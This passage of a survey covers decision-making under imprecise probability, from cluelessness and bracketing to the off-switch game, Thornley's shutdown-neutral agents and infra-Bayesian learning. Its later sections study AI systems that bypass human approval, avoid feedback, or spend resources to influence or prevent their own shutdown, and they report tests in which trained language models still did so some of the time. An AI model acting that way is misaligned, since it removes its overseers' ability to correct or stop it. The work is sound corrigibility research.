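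He has since restated the argument in three steps. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, who could weigh all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we cannot say what that idealised self would conclude. Third, our understanding of how any action affects the whole future is too coarse.

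DiGiovanni argues that a best guess does not help, because we have no reason to pick one number over many others. Someone who puts the chance that a pause would help at 0.55 may be unable to say why it is not 0.49, which would favour opposing the pause. He also denies that the consequences we are unaware of cancel out. Discovering one of them should change what we expect of the rest, so we have no grounds for treating the good and bad ones as exactly balanced. A critic answered that we would learn from such discoveries which way to correct our estimates. DiGiovanni replied that they support corrections in several directions, and that the right overall correction is unclear.

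DiGiovanni needs more than the claim that precise numbers are arbitrary, because the limits of a range can be arbitrary too. If the lower limit were 0.51 instead of 0.45, maximality would require the agent to support the pause, so he has to show that probabilities both above and below 0.5 are reasonable given the evidence.

### The forecasting record

Lewis thinks people make better decisions when they try to maximise expected value with precise numbers. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and he argues that similar judgement should let us do the same when we guess which actions do more good. Even if our guesses about policies like the pause are right only 51% of the time, following them has an expected score of 0.02, which could matter a great deal when enough is at stake.

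DiGiovanni replies that "better decisions" here means better on average over some set of past problems. Applying that average to a new problem requires a precise probability that the new problem is like the old ones. He adds that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences correlate with the truth. The possibilities that occur to us may be a biased sample, so our guesses could even be worse than chance.

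The first reply proves too much, because any method that works on many kinds of problem gains some support for use on the next one. But that support weakens as the new problem becomes less like the old ones. Forecasters can check a prediction about an election within months, but nobody has been able to check one about how a policy will affect the next thousand years. Mogensen also notes that intuitive guesses about which projects will work have a poor record when tested. The forecasting record is therefore good evidence for precise estimates of a pause's effects over the next few years, but it is much less clear whether it gives us even a 1% advantage when we consider the whole future.

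### Whether the width is chosen to get the result

Mogensen admits he cannot prove that a rational agent's credal set must be wide enough for his conclusion. There is no accepted theory of how imprecise beliefs should match evidence, so he relies largely on an intuition that he thinks is strong and widely shared. Readers may therefore suspect that defenders of cluelessness widen the set until it contains a distribution favoring each option.

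But the set does not have to be very wide when the stakes are large. In the donation example, a rise of 6 percentage points in the probability of depletion cancels the nets' advantage of 9 for the two children. If the stakes for future generations were a thousand times larger, a rise of 0.006 percentage points would be enough. To avoid Mogensen's conclusion, an agent would have to be confident that the nets raise the risk by less than that.

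It is harder to explain why we aren't clueless all the time. Greaves observes that choosing a degree, taking a job or having children also involves conflicting reasons that we cannot weigh precisely, yet most people manage without much distress. She suggests that the worry about charity is either excessive too or has a different source. DiGiovanni answers that two actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse model. He thinks decisions about the whole future meet this condition, because we understand the mechanisms poorly and have often discovered considerations that reversed earlier conclusions. This test is not circular, but people can still disagree about which ways of filling in the details are reasonable.

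### Has a rule that permits everything failed?

A decision rule is supposed to help us decide, so one that permits every option may seem useless. David Thorstad and Mogensen make a similar complaint, that rules for imprecise beliefs can be too permissive. Kollin and colleagues reply that a model of belief should describe what we believe and should not be tested against intuitions about how we ought to choose. Their reply defends the use of credal sets to model belief, but it does not make maximality more helpful.

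DiGiovanni accepts that we have to choose something, but says this does not give us an impartial reason for our choice. He thinks honesty, compassion and other values can still guide us when total consequences cannot, so he does not conclude that nothing matters.

Some of his critics propose a wager. If we are clueless, they argue, no option is better than the one we already favoured, so we may as well act as if we were not clueless. This works only when we have no other reasons that bear on the choice. Suppose a campaigner could help bring about a pause by lying to the public. If she knows that the pause would do enormous good, she might think the lie justified. If she is clueless about whether it would do good, she no longer has that reason to lie, but she still has a reason to be honest.

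Greaves worries instead that maximality, by permitting every option, makes cluelessness seem like a choice between two equally good bales of hay, which should not trouble anyone. She finds it more promising to say that when the agent's distributions disagree, it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. This may explain why the choice feels uncomfortable, but it gives the agent no more guidance than maximality does.

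Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition held with the critiques week drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first place with an essay on third actions and mixed actions, but the judges did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, so their decision is weak evidence that the argument withstood its critics.

### Bracketing

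Many people would say that the agent should buy the nets and ignore effects it knows nothing about. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a rule they call bracketing. In the bottom-up version, the agent sets aside every beneficiary for whom the better option depends on which of its distributions is used, and compares the totals for everyone else. In the donation example, it sets aside future generations, and the nets are then better by 10 to 1.

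However, this version can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose the agent knows nothing about how likely heads is, and chooses between two ways of helping Ann, Bob and Carol.

| Option | Ann, Bob, Carol on heads | Ann, Bob, Carol on tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Second | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

The agent cannot tell which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so it ignores the effects on both and chooses the first option because it is better for Ann. Yet the second option does more good however the coin lands. The agent's choice also depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. If we count Bob and Carol as one, the agent knows that the second option is better for them and chooses it. This dependence matters in practice because our actions affect who will exist. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and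 time instead of people.

They prefer a top-down version, in which the agent looks for the largest groups for which it can compare the options. The agent can compare these two options for all three people together, so it chooses the second. In the donation example, the largest such group is the two children, so the agent still buys the nets.

The top-down version also has an odd feature. Suppose we add Dan, who gets 1 from the first option and nothing from the second. The first option is then better for Ann and Bob as a group, and for Carol and Dan as a group, but the second is better for all four. Kollin and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that Bob's and Carol's uncertain gains add up to a certain one only when we consider them together. That seems a good explanation, since either Bob or Carol always gets 20, and we miss this if we split the group.

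Both versions can also rank options in a circle. We can see this with the earlier coin, where gamble A pays 10 on heads and gamble B pays 10 on tails.

| Option | Person alive now | Future person |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | A |
| Second | 2 | B |
| Third | 1 | A + 3 |

The agent cannot compare A with B, or B with A + 3, so the effects on the person alive now decide those comparisons. The first option beats the second, and the second beats the third. But the third beats the first, because the future person gains 3 for certain and the person alive now loses only 2.

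For circles like this, Kollin and colleagues suggest rules that remove an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. One such rule permits all three options here, even though the third option's total is 1 higher than the first's whichever way the coin lands. The agent could avoid this by first discarding any option that is worse than another under every distribution. Kollin and colleagues also extend bracketing to sequences of choices and show that their extension avoids money pumps.

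Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. Bracketing gives a less appealing answer about the AI pause. Suppose the agent's range of 0.45 to 0.65 applies to everyone whom a disaster could affect, and a volunteer must spend one dull afternoon supporting the pause. Kollin and colleagues suggest that we may treat short episodes of a life as separate beneficiaries. The volunteer's afternoon is then the only beneficiary for which the agent can compare the options. Under both versions of bracketing, the agent should therefore do nothing, so a trivial burden decides a question about the survival of humanity.

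## Should AI systems allow for incomplete preferences?

An AI system that acts for people can misread what they want if its designers assume that people can rank every pair of options. Designers also have to decide whether the system's own preferences should be incomplete, and some researchers think certain kinds of incomplete preferences would make the system easier to shut down.

### The off-switch game

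*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action gives the human a utility of U, and switching the robot off gives 0.

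*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, her utility is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

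A human who knows U and never makes a mistake gets whichever is larger, U or 0. This is at least as good as U and at least as good as 0, whatever U is, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot then has a reason not to disable its off switch, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch.

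### Humans who make mistakes

Asking can do harm if Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer. Let G be the average of max(U, 0), which is Rob's expected gain from booking only when she would like the hotel. Let L be the average of max(−U, 0), the expected loss from booking when she would not. Booking without asking is worth G − L. If Alice answers wrongly with probability e, however much is at stake, asking is worth

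(1 − e)G − eL.

Asking is better than both booking and doing nothing when e is less than min(G, L)/(G + L). In the example, G is 18 and L is 8, so Rob should ask if Alice is wrong less than about 31% of the time. If Rob instead thinks her utility is anywhere from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, and the limit falls to about 1.2%. If Rob is certain that she would like the hotel, L is 0, and any chance of a mistake makes asking worse than booking.

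People are unlikely to make mistakes with the same probability in every case. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and show that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this analysis treats an irrational human as minimising her own utility, and that its robot never learns her preferences.

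In their version, the human first sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses it to learn her utility function ν with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a probability distribution over whole functions and so keeps track of how uncertain each estimate is. The human makes more mistakes when two options are close. She picks z over y with probability

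Φ((ν(z) − ν(y)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and σ measures how error-prone she is. If σ is 1, she picks the better option 76% of the time when it is better by 1, and 98% of the time when it is better by 3. The robot then acts, keeps the status quo or defers to her. The table shows when deferring is the best choice.

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
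|---|---|---|
| Human never makes mistakes | Ties with the robot's best alternative | Always optimal |
| Human sometimes makes mistakes | Never optimal | Depends on the size of the uncertainty and the mistakes |

Even a small cost of communicating breaks the tie in the first row, so a robot that is certain of Alice's utility never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes. An uncertain robot will accept a limited cost to get an answer. If Alice makes no mistakes, Rob would accept a cost of up to 8 in the first hotel example, but only 0.5 in the second.

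Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had four robots learn from those preferences, each with a different method. The robot that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. The other three tracked their uncertainty, exactly or approximately, and made similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

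The theorem guarantees the first result. The similarity of the other three is more informative, since exact calculations are often too slow to use. But the simulated humans made exactly the kind of mistakes that the robots' model assumed, so the simulations do not test what happens when that assumption is wrong.

### Forcing people to choose

Developers often train language models on human preferences by asking a person which of two answers is better. She usually has no option to say that she can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues argue that without that option, a rational person looks as if she makes mistakes.

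Suppose Alice cares about two things, and her two utilities are 1 and 0 for option x, and 0 and 1 for option y. Neither option is better on both, so she is undecided. When someone forces her to choose, she puts some weight w on the first utility and 1 − w on the second, and picks the option with the higher total. She picks x if w is above 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the weight varies from one choice to the next, following a Beta distribution with mean t and a strength s, which makes the weight vary less when it is larger. For large s, they show that the probability of picking x is approximately

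Φ(D / (τ|d₁ − d₂|)), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s.

Here d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which x beats y on each utility, and D = td₁ + (1 − t)d₂ is x's lead at the average weight.

If t is 0.6 and s is 24, then τ is 0.1. The lead D is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and |d₁ − d₂| is 2, so Alice picks x with probability Φ(0.2/0.2) = Φ(1), or about 84%, and picks y the other 16% of the time. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that x is better by 0.2 and that she is careless. The earlier result implies that the robot will never defer to her if it is certain of this utility function.

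But she appears to make mistakes only when her values conflict. If x were better on both utilities, she would pick it whatever weight came to mind.

Forced choices also hide the difference between indecision and indifference. If t is 0.5, Alice picks each option half of the time, as someone who considered them equally good might. We can apply the small-improvement test by adding 0.1 to both of x's utilities. Someone who was indifferent would now always pick x, but Alice picks it only about 69% of the time. A robot could notice this pattern if it saw her face the same choice many times, but it could still mistake her for someone with one utility function who finds it hard to tell similar options apart. Choices with higher stakes could help the robot distinguish the two. If t is 0.6 and we multiply all the utilities by 100, a person who just has trouble with close options will reliably pick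 x, while Alice will still pick y 16% of the time.

### Does the robot need to model the gaps?

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that we must abandon the assumption that human preferences are complete. But in their forced-choice result, the robot stops deferring only if it is also certain about the human's utility function. A robot could assume that her preferences are complete and still be uncertain about how she weighs her two utilities.

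Suppose Alice currently has y, and the robot thinks her average weight t is either 0.6, which makes x better by 0.2, or 0.4, which makes it worse by 0.2. Let r be the robot's probability that x is better. Alice makes the choice that fits her average weight 84% of the time. Compared with keeping y, replacing it with x without asking is worth 0.2(2r − 1), and asking is worth 0.2(r − 0.16). The robot should therefore ask whenever r is between about 0.16 and 0.84. It defers to Alice even though it wrongly assumes that she can compare every pair of options.

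This works only while the robot has little data. If r starts at 0.5, the robot will stop asking as soon as Alice has picked x two more times than y, because r is then about 0.97. If the robot keeps watching, it will become almost certain that x is better, although Alice is as undecided as before. The assumption of completeness therefore matters in the long run, because it makes the robot treat a lasting conflict of values as a settled preference with some noise.

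The alternative is to let Alice say that she would accept either option, and to have the robot learn several utility functions. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' examples, a person with two utilities chooses between options that the robot knows only by number. Option 6.8 has utilities of about 9.5 and 3.1, both higher than option 2.8's, so she rejects option 2.8. Option 5.2 has utilities of about 9.1 and 8.9, which are lower than option 6.8's on the first utility and higher on the second, so she keeps both options. From 100 such choices, the robot recovers two functions that would lead to the same choices.

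Benavoli and colleagues say that deferring to a rational human is then "never dominated", meaning that no alternative is better on every utility. This is weaker than their earlier result, in which deferring was optimal. If the robot knows that x is better on one of Alice's utilities and y on the other, it has no preference between replacing y and asking her, so a rule like maximality permits it to replace y without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that an undecided robot takes no action, but this is an extra rule that does not follow from dropping completeness.

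Even the weaker result seems to hold only if the robot considers each possible pair of utilities separately. Suppose an action will change Alice's two utilities by either 3 and −1 or −1 and 3, and the robot considers these equally likely. In both cases Alice is undecided, and in Benavoli and colleagues' model she then keeps the status quo. Asking her therefore leaves both utilities unchanged, while acting without asking raises each by 1 in expectation. A robot that compares expected values would act without asking her, although she has made no mistake. Robots that recognise indecision may therefore need a separate instruction to consult people about it.

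### Conflicting values, precise beliefs

In this model, the gaps in Alice's preferences come from a conflict between her values, not from a credal set. The robot has one probability distribution over what her utilities might be and updates it by Bayes' rule. Benavoli and colleagues argue that many people in machine learning confuse imprecise learning with precise learning about someone whose preferences are incomplete. They add that a precise learner can also learn another agent's lower expectations, which would represent imprecise beliefs.

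Their results are therefore a reason to build robots that can represent undecided people, but not to give those robots imprecise beliefs. In some experiments, people remained undecided even when they knew all the probabilities, which suggests that incomplete preferences are often the right thing to model.

### Would a robot with a credal set still ask?

Neth argues that a robot may fail to defer because it does not value learning. The argument for deferring resembles Good's theorem about free evidence, but Neth points out that the theorem does not cover agents that have imprecise probabilities, give special weight to the worst outcomes, or are unsure whether they will update by Bayes' rule. A realistic AI system probably should be unsure whether it will update this way, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

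This objection does not seem to affect the original game. If Alice always gives the right answer and Rob always follows it, then whatever her utility is, asking is at least as good as booking. Asking therefore has at least as high an expected value under every distribution in any credal set, so even a maximin robot can ask without expecting to do worse. Rob also does not need to update correctly, because Alice makes the decision.

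The objection applies when Rob does not know how to interpret Alice's answer and must decide for itself. Suppose her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be 60 or −40. She uses one of the words "grand" and "simple" for hotels she likes and the other for hotels she dislikes. Rob's probability that "grand" is her word of praise ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. As with White's painted coin, Rob's probability that she likes the hotel dilates from 0.5 to the range 0.1 to 0.9, whichever word she uses for it. The expected utility of booking then ranges from −30 to 50.

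Under the maximin rule, Rob would not book after either answer from Alice, so Rob would pay up to 10, the value of booking without asking, to avoid hearing her answer. Maximality permits Rob either to ask or to pay to avoid asking. Designers who give a robot a credal set should therefore worry less about whether it will accept a clear "no" and more about whether it will seek out unclear feedback.

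### Answers that may be wrong

Neth's other objection, which applies to precise robots too, is that people misspeak, lie, and deceive themselves about what they want. When Rob thinks Alice's utility is anywhere from −10 to 90, a 2% chance of a misleading answer is enough to make it better to book without asking. Rob would still be willing to listen if it could then decide for itself, but this wouldn't be deference, because it would book no matter what Alice said.

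For any chance of error above zero, some robot is confident enough in its plan to go ahead. Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of the game. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a robot's utility function correctly, but they now have to specify its initial beliefs about human preferences, which may be just as hard. A single failure could matter a great deal if the robot's plan is irreversible. In another of Russell's examples, a robot could stop climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

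Benavoli and colleagues respond to objections that match Neth's. They answer the call for imprecise probabilities with their distinction between precise learning and incomplete preferences. To the objection that exact updating is too hard, they reply that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty. They have allowed for human error from the start, and they argue that a human has no reason to lie to a robot that maximises her utility, although this may change with several humans or several robots. They accept that how AI systems should keep updating their beliefs is an open problem.

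These replies show how to build a robot that often defers, but they do not refute Neth's claim that deference is not guaranteed. Benavoli and colleagues agree with Neth about human error, since their results show that an uncertain robot may or may not defer to a human who makes mistakes. The reply about imprecise probabilities also does not help someone who thinks a robot lacks the evidence for a precise distribution over human preferences.

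But robots should not always defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI assistant each know something that the other does not. In one example, the assistant can run code on the human's computer. The table shows the payoffs, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
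| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant can see the type of code but not the version. Suppose the human knows only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. Their best policy is for the assistant always to ask before running the code and for her to agree only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she knows her exact version, they do better when the assistant runs type A code without asking. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so she refuses only if she has version 1.0, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

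The robot therefore asks less often when the human knows more, and the human is better off as a result. A robot's failure to ask is a problem mainly when it is wrongly confident, which is hard to judge from outside. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees no longer hold when the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world.

### An agent with no preference about when it shuts down

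In the off-switch game, the robot lets people turn it off because it is uncertain about what they want. Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences of their own does not depend on this uncertainty.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's theorem, which motivates this proposal. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will reliably choose to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. The assumptions include that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it reasons backwards from later choices, and that it cares about interfering with the button only because of the consequences. They do not include completeness,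 and the theorem does not cover an agent that has no preference either way.

Thornley therefore suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown. Such an agent would rather collect 4 coins than 3 before an early shutdown, and 10 rather than 9 before a late one. It has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, however many coins it collects in each.

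An agent that was indifferent between 3 coins with an early shutdown and 10 coins with a late one would prefer 4 coins with an early shutdown to 10 with a late one, so it would try to cause the early shutdown. To avoid this, the agent must still lack a preference however many coins we add to either option. In the earlier example of a coin with an uncertain bias, by contrast, a bonus above 4 settled the agent's choice. We can represent Thornley's agent with an unlimited set of utility functions. Each function counts the coins and adds some number c if shutdown is late, where c can be any positive or negative number. However many coins we add to one option, some of these functions still assign higher utility to the other.

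*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that an agent with such preferences would plausibly not spend resources to hasten or delay its shutdown. The table gives an example.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late | Average number of coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Pay to protect the button | 0.1 | 2 | 9 | 8.3 |

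An agent that maximises its expected number of coins pays to protect the button. Thornley's agent can notice that leaving the button alone brings one more coin whether shutdown is early or late. If it compares its options separately for early and late shutdown, it will not pay.

However, the lack of preference is not enough to produce this result. With the unlimited set of utility functions, the expected utility of paying minus that of leaving the button alone is 1.8 + 0.4c, which is positive for some values of c and negative for others, so maximality permits the agent to pay. To be safe, the agent also needs a principle that forbids it to give up coins at every length just to change the chances of each length. This principle is separate from incompleteness, although it makes sense only for an agent that has no preference between lengths.

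### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to move around small grids and collect coins, with the option of pressing a button that delayed shutdown. The training method, DReST, gives an agent less reward if it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent does best if it varies the length at random and collects as many coins as it can at each length.

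They measured neutrality about length by

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent ends up with length l. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half of the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The other measure, usefulness, is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected at that length, averaged over lengths. The agents learned to score well on both measures.

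Cullen, Garland and colleagues applied the method to larger neural networks and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They report that the agents were more useful than conventionally trained agents on tests they had not trained on, by 11% with one learning algorithm and 18% with another. Two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored close to the maximum on both measures.

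They then gave the language models a kind of choice that was not in their training, in which a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

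These results are more reassuring if we always use a model's most likely answer, because it will then almost never pay to influence shutdown. If we instead pick answers at random according to their probabilities, as is common, Qwen will still pay about 30% of the time, whereas a fully neutral agent would never pay. Training a model to vary its choices might also make it less decisive when one option is clearly worse.

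Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests four language models and reports smaller effects. The share of answers that influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower on a further test where a model had little to gain from influencing shutdown. The method therefore seems to carry over partly to new situations, but less well when a model has more to gain.

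The experiments also do not settle whether these agents are undecided in Kaplan's sense. An agent that keeps randomising when one length offers more coins passes a version of the small-improvement test, so it is not indifferent in that choice. But DReST gives every series of choices a single numerical reward, which is highest when the agent varies the length. An agent that maximises this reward over the whole series has complete preferences, but in each choice it still behaves as if its preferences were incomplete. For current systems, the behaviour may be all that matters. For a more capable system, we would want to know which description is correct, because the two kinds of agent might behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

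### The cost of not caring about length

Thorstad thinks neutrality makes agents much worse at their tasks. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that she either will or won't go to jail for not paying her taxes, and that either way she is better off keeping the money. She ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of time it might have, but ignores that it could do more with more time.

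For example, suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before an early shutdown, or press a button and collect 100 before a later one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 50.5 on average, and the loss grows with the number of coins available later. Both agents have the maximum usefulness score, because the score measures an agent only against the best it could have done at the same length. The gains of 11% and 18% therefore do not resolve Thorstad's objection. He notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the difference between their measure and usefulness in the ordinary sense.

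Some of this loss is unavoidable, because Thornley wants to prevent agents that will do anything to gain more time. But the proposal also affects cases where nobody wants the agent to stop. A delivery robot that was neutral about length might recharge its battery only half of the time. People could recharge it themselves or make charging automatic, but they would have to foresee each such case. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments do not show that resistance is likely enough to justify it.

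### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues propose that, when it comes to shutdown, an AI system should care only about whether it does what people tell it. Thorstad makes a related point about his dog, whose preference depends on whether someone has made a request. The dog wants to eat something he has found in the street but drops it when asked.

Their robot has two kinds of value, one for its task and one for staying on or shutting down. They assume that neither affects the other, so we can add them. If the robot always gave the same value to staying on, it would either ignore every instruction to shut down or shut down when people wanted it to continue. They therefore add an amount γ whenever the robot obeys.

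| | Robot stays on | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Told to stay on | Task value + γ | Task value |
| Told to shut down | Task value | Task value + γ |

The robot always obeys if γ is larger than anything it could gain on its task by disobeying. If a task is worth at most 10, a γ of 11 is enough. But it would not be enough if disobeying let the robot finish two such tasks, and there is no limit to how many tasks there might be. Making γ infinite would not help, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the robot would no longer prefer a good way of doing its task to a bad one.

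Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ranking. The robot compares options first by whether they obey the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. It therefore prefers obeying to disobeying, however much the task is worth, and among the options that obey, it picks the one that is best for the task.

This ranking is complete, but it violates the continuity axiom, because even a small chance of disobeying outweighs any chance of a better result on the task. Benavoli and colleagues' solution to the shutdown problem therefore does not depend on incomplete preferences, so their case for allowing them is about how an AI system should model people.

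They doubt that a robot could learn such a ranking reliably from examples of human choices. If the examples did not record what people had told the robot to do, it would learn to prefer whatever people had wanted in most of the examples. They suggest building the first level into the system and letting it learn only the value of its task, but leave how to do this to future work.

Rankings of this kind also become impractical when the robot is uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch coffee by car. Benavoli and colleagues think the shutdown instruction mostly avoids this problem because it is clear and its effects are easy to predict. But a robot can rarely be certain that it will receive and carry out an instruction. If one more test of its microphone slightly raised the chance that it would obey, it would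 run the test before doing any work, and it might keep testing indefinitely.

The robot might also try to stop people from telling it to shut down. It obeys whether people tell it to stay on or to shut down, but it can usually get more done if it stays on. If it could give up a little now to make a shutdown instruction less likely, doing so would tie with not doing so at the first level of its ranking and come out ahead at the second. The model avoids this problem only because it treats the instruction as fixed. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered choices over time and that, as Thornley points out, an agent may give something up now to gain control of the button later.

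Thornley's proposal deals with this stage, because a neutral agent does not use resources to influence whether it is shut down. The two ideas may therefore work better together than separately. Benavoli and colleagues note that lexicographic rankings can be incomplete, so a system could put obedience first and still have no preference about which instruction it receives. It would then also have Thornley's problem with tasks that need more time.

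## How can a learning system act on a set of probabilities?

A robot that uses Bayes' rule to learn about people or machines can only choose among the hypotheses it started with. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of those hypotheses is true, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. If the learner gives the true hypothesis a positive probability, its predictions will eventually match what it observes, but if none of its hypotheses is true, it may never predict well, however much data it collects.

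Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has one fixed bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely, but the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After 31 tosses the learner has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses all land tails, which lowers the learner's probability of heads to about 0.34 just before 64 heads in a row. The learner favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of every run, and it grows more confident about the bias as the runs get longer.

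Adding doubling runs to the list would fix this case, but no learner can list everything. Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that an exact description of the physical world would need far more computation than any agent in it has. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy presents in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP as a mathematical framework for dealing with this problem. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, it builds on imprecise probability.

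### Hypotheses that leave something open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the hypothesis that every second coin toss lands heads is compatible with any pattern in the other tosses. It corresponds to a credal set containing every distribution under which every second toss is certain to land heads.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights. People from one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The total number of leisure trips is steady on average, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis therefore specifies the expected number of leisure trips and the expected number of trips on the crossing road, and its credal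 set contains every distribution with those two averages.

To see what the algorithm should do, suppose there are 800 leisure trips and 400 trips on the crossing road each day. Each light has a 60-second cycle, in which red and green must each last at least 10 seconds. The table shows the total waiting time in seconds.

| Red light for beach and cinema drivers | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
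|---|---|---|
| 20 and 50 seconds | 8,333 | 22,333 |
| 30 and 30 seconds | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 50 and 20 seconds | 22,333 | 8,333 |

The maximin rule picks 30 seconds for both, which guarantees an expected wait of at most 12,000 seconds. A precise planner that expects an even split would make the same choice. But a precise planner that estimates the split from past days will move towards the settings in the top row after a long run of beach weather, and will do badly when the weather changes. The infra-Bayesian planner learns the two averages from data but does not estimate the split.

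This also avoids belief inertia, in which an agent with a very wide credal set may never narrow it. The infra-Bayesian agent learns by ruling out whole hypotheses, so it can learn even if the set of probabilities within each hypothesis stays wide.

### Planning and regret

On each of T rounds, the agent takes an action a, sees an observation o and receives a reward r(a, o). A hypothesis M assigns each action a credal set M(a), and the environment may pick any distribution from that set, even one that depends on what the agent did earlier. The agent's regret is

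T · max min E_μ[r(a, o)] − E[Σ r(a_t, o_t)],

where the maximum is over actions, the minimum is over the distributions μ in M(a), and a_t and o_t are the action and observation in round t. Appel and Kosoy use the largest value this can take in any environment that fits M. Regret is therefore the gap between the best payoff the agent could have guaranteed if it had known M and what it actually gets. In the traffic example, an algorithm that averages 12,500 seconds of waiting over 100 days has a regret of 50,000 seconds.

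A stricter standard would compare the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. If everyone had gone to the beach, this standard would be 8,333 seconds a day. Appel and Kosoy reject it because in some multi-step problems, any learner's regret would grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The infra-Bayesian standard is less pessimistic than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If most drivers always go to the beach, the hypothesis that they do is true, and so is the looser one about the total. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis does about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. But it gets the benefit of the tighter hypothesis only if that hypothesis is on its list. A hypothesis that allows anything is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible payoff. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the realizability assumption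 without removing it, because someone still has to supply a hypothesis that is both true and informative.

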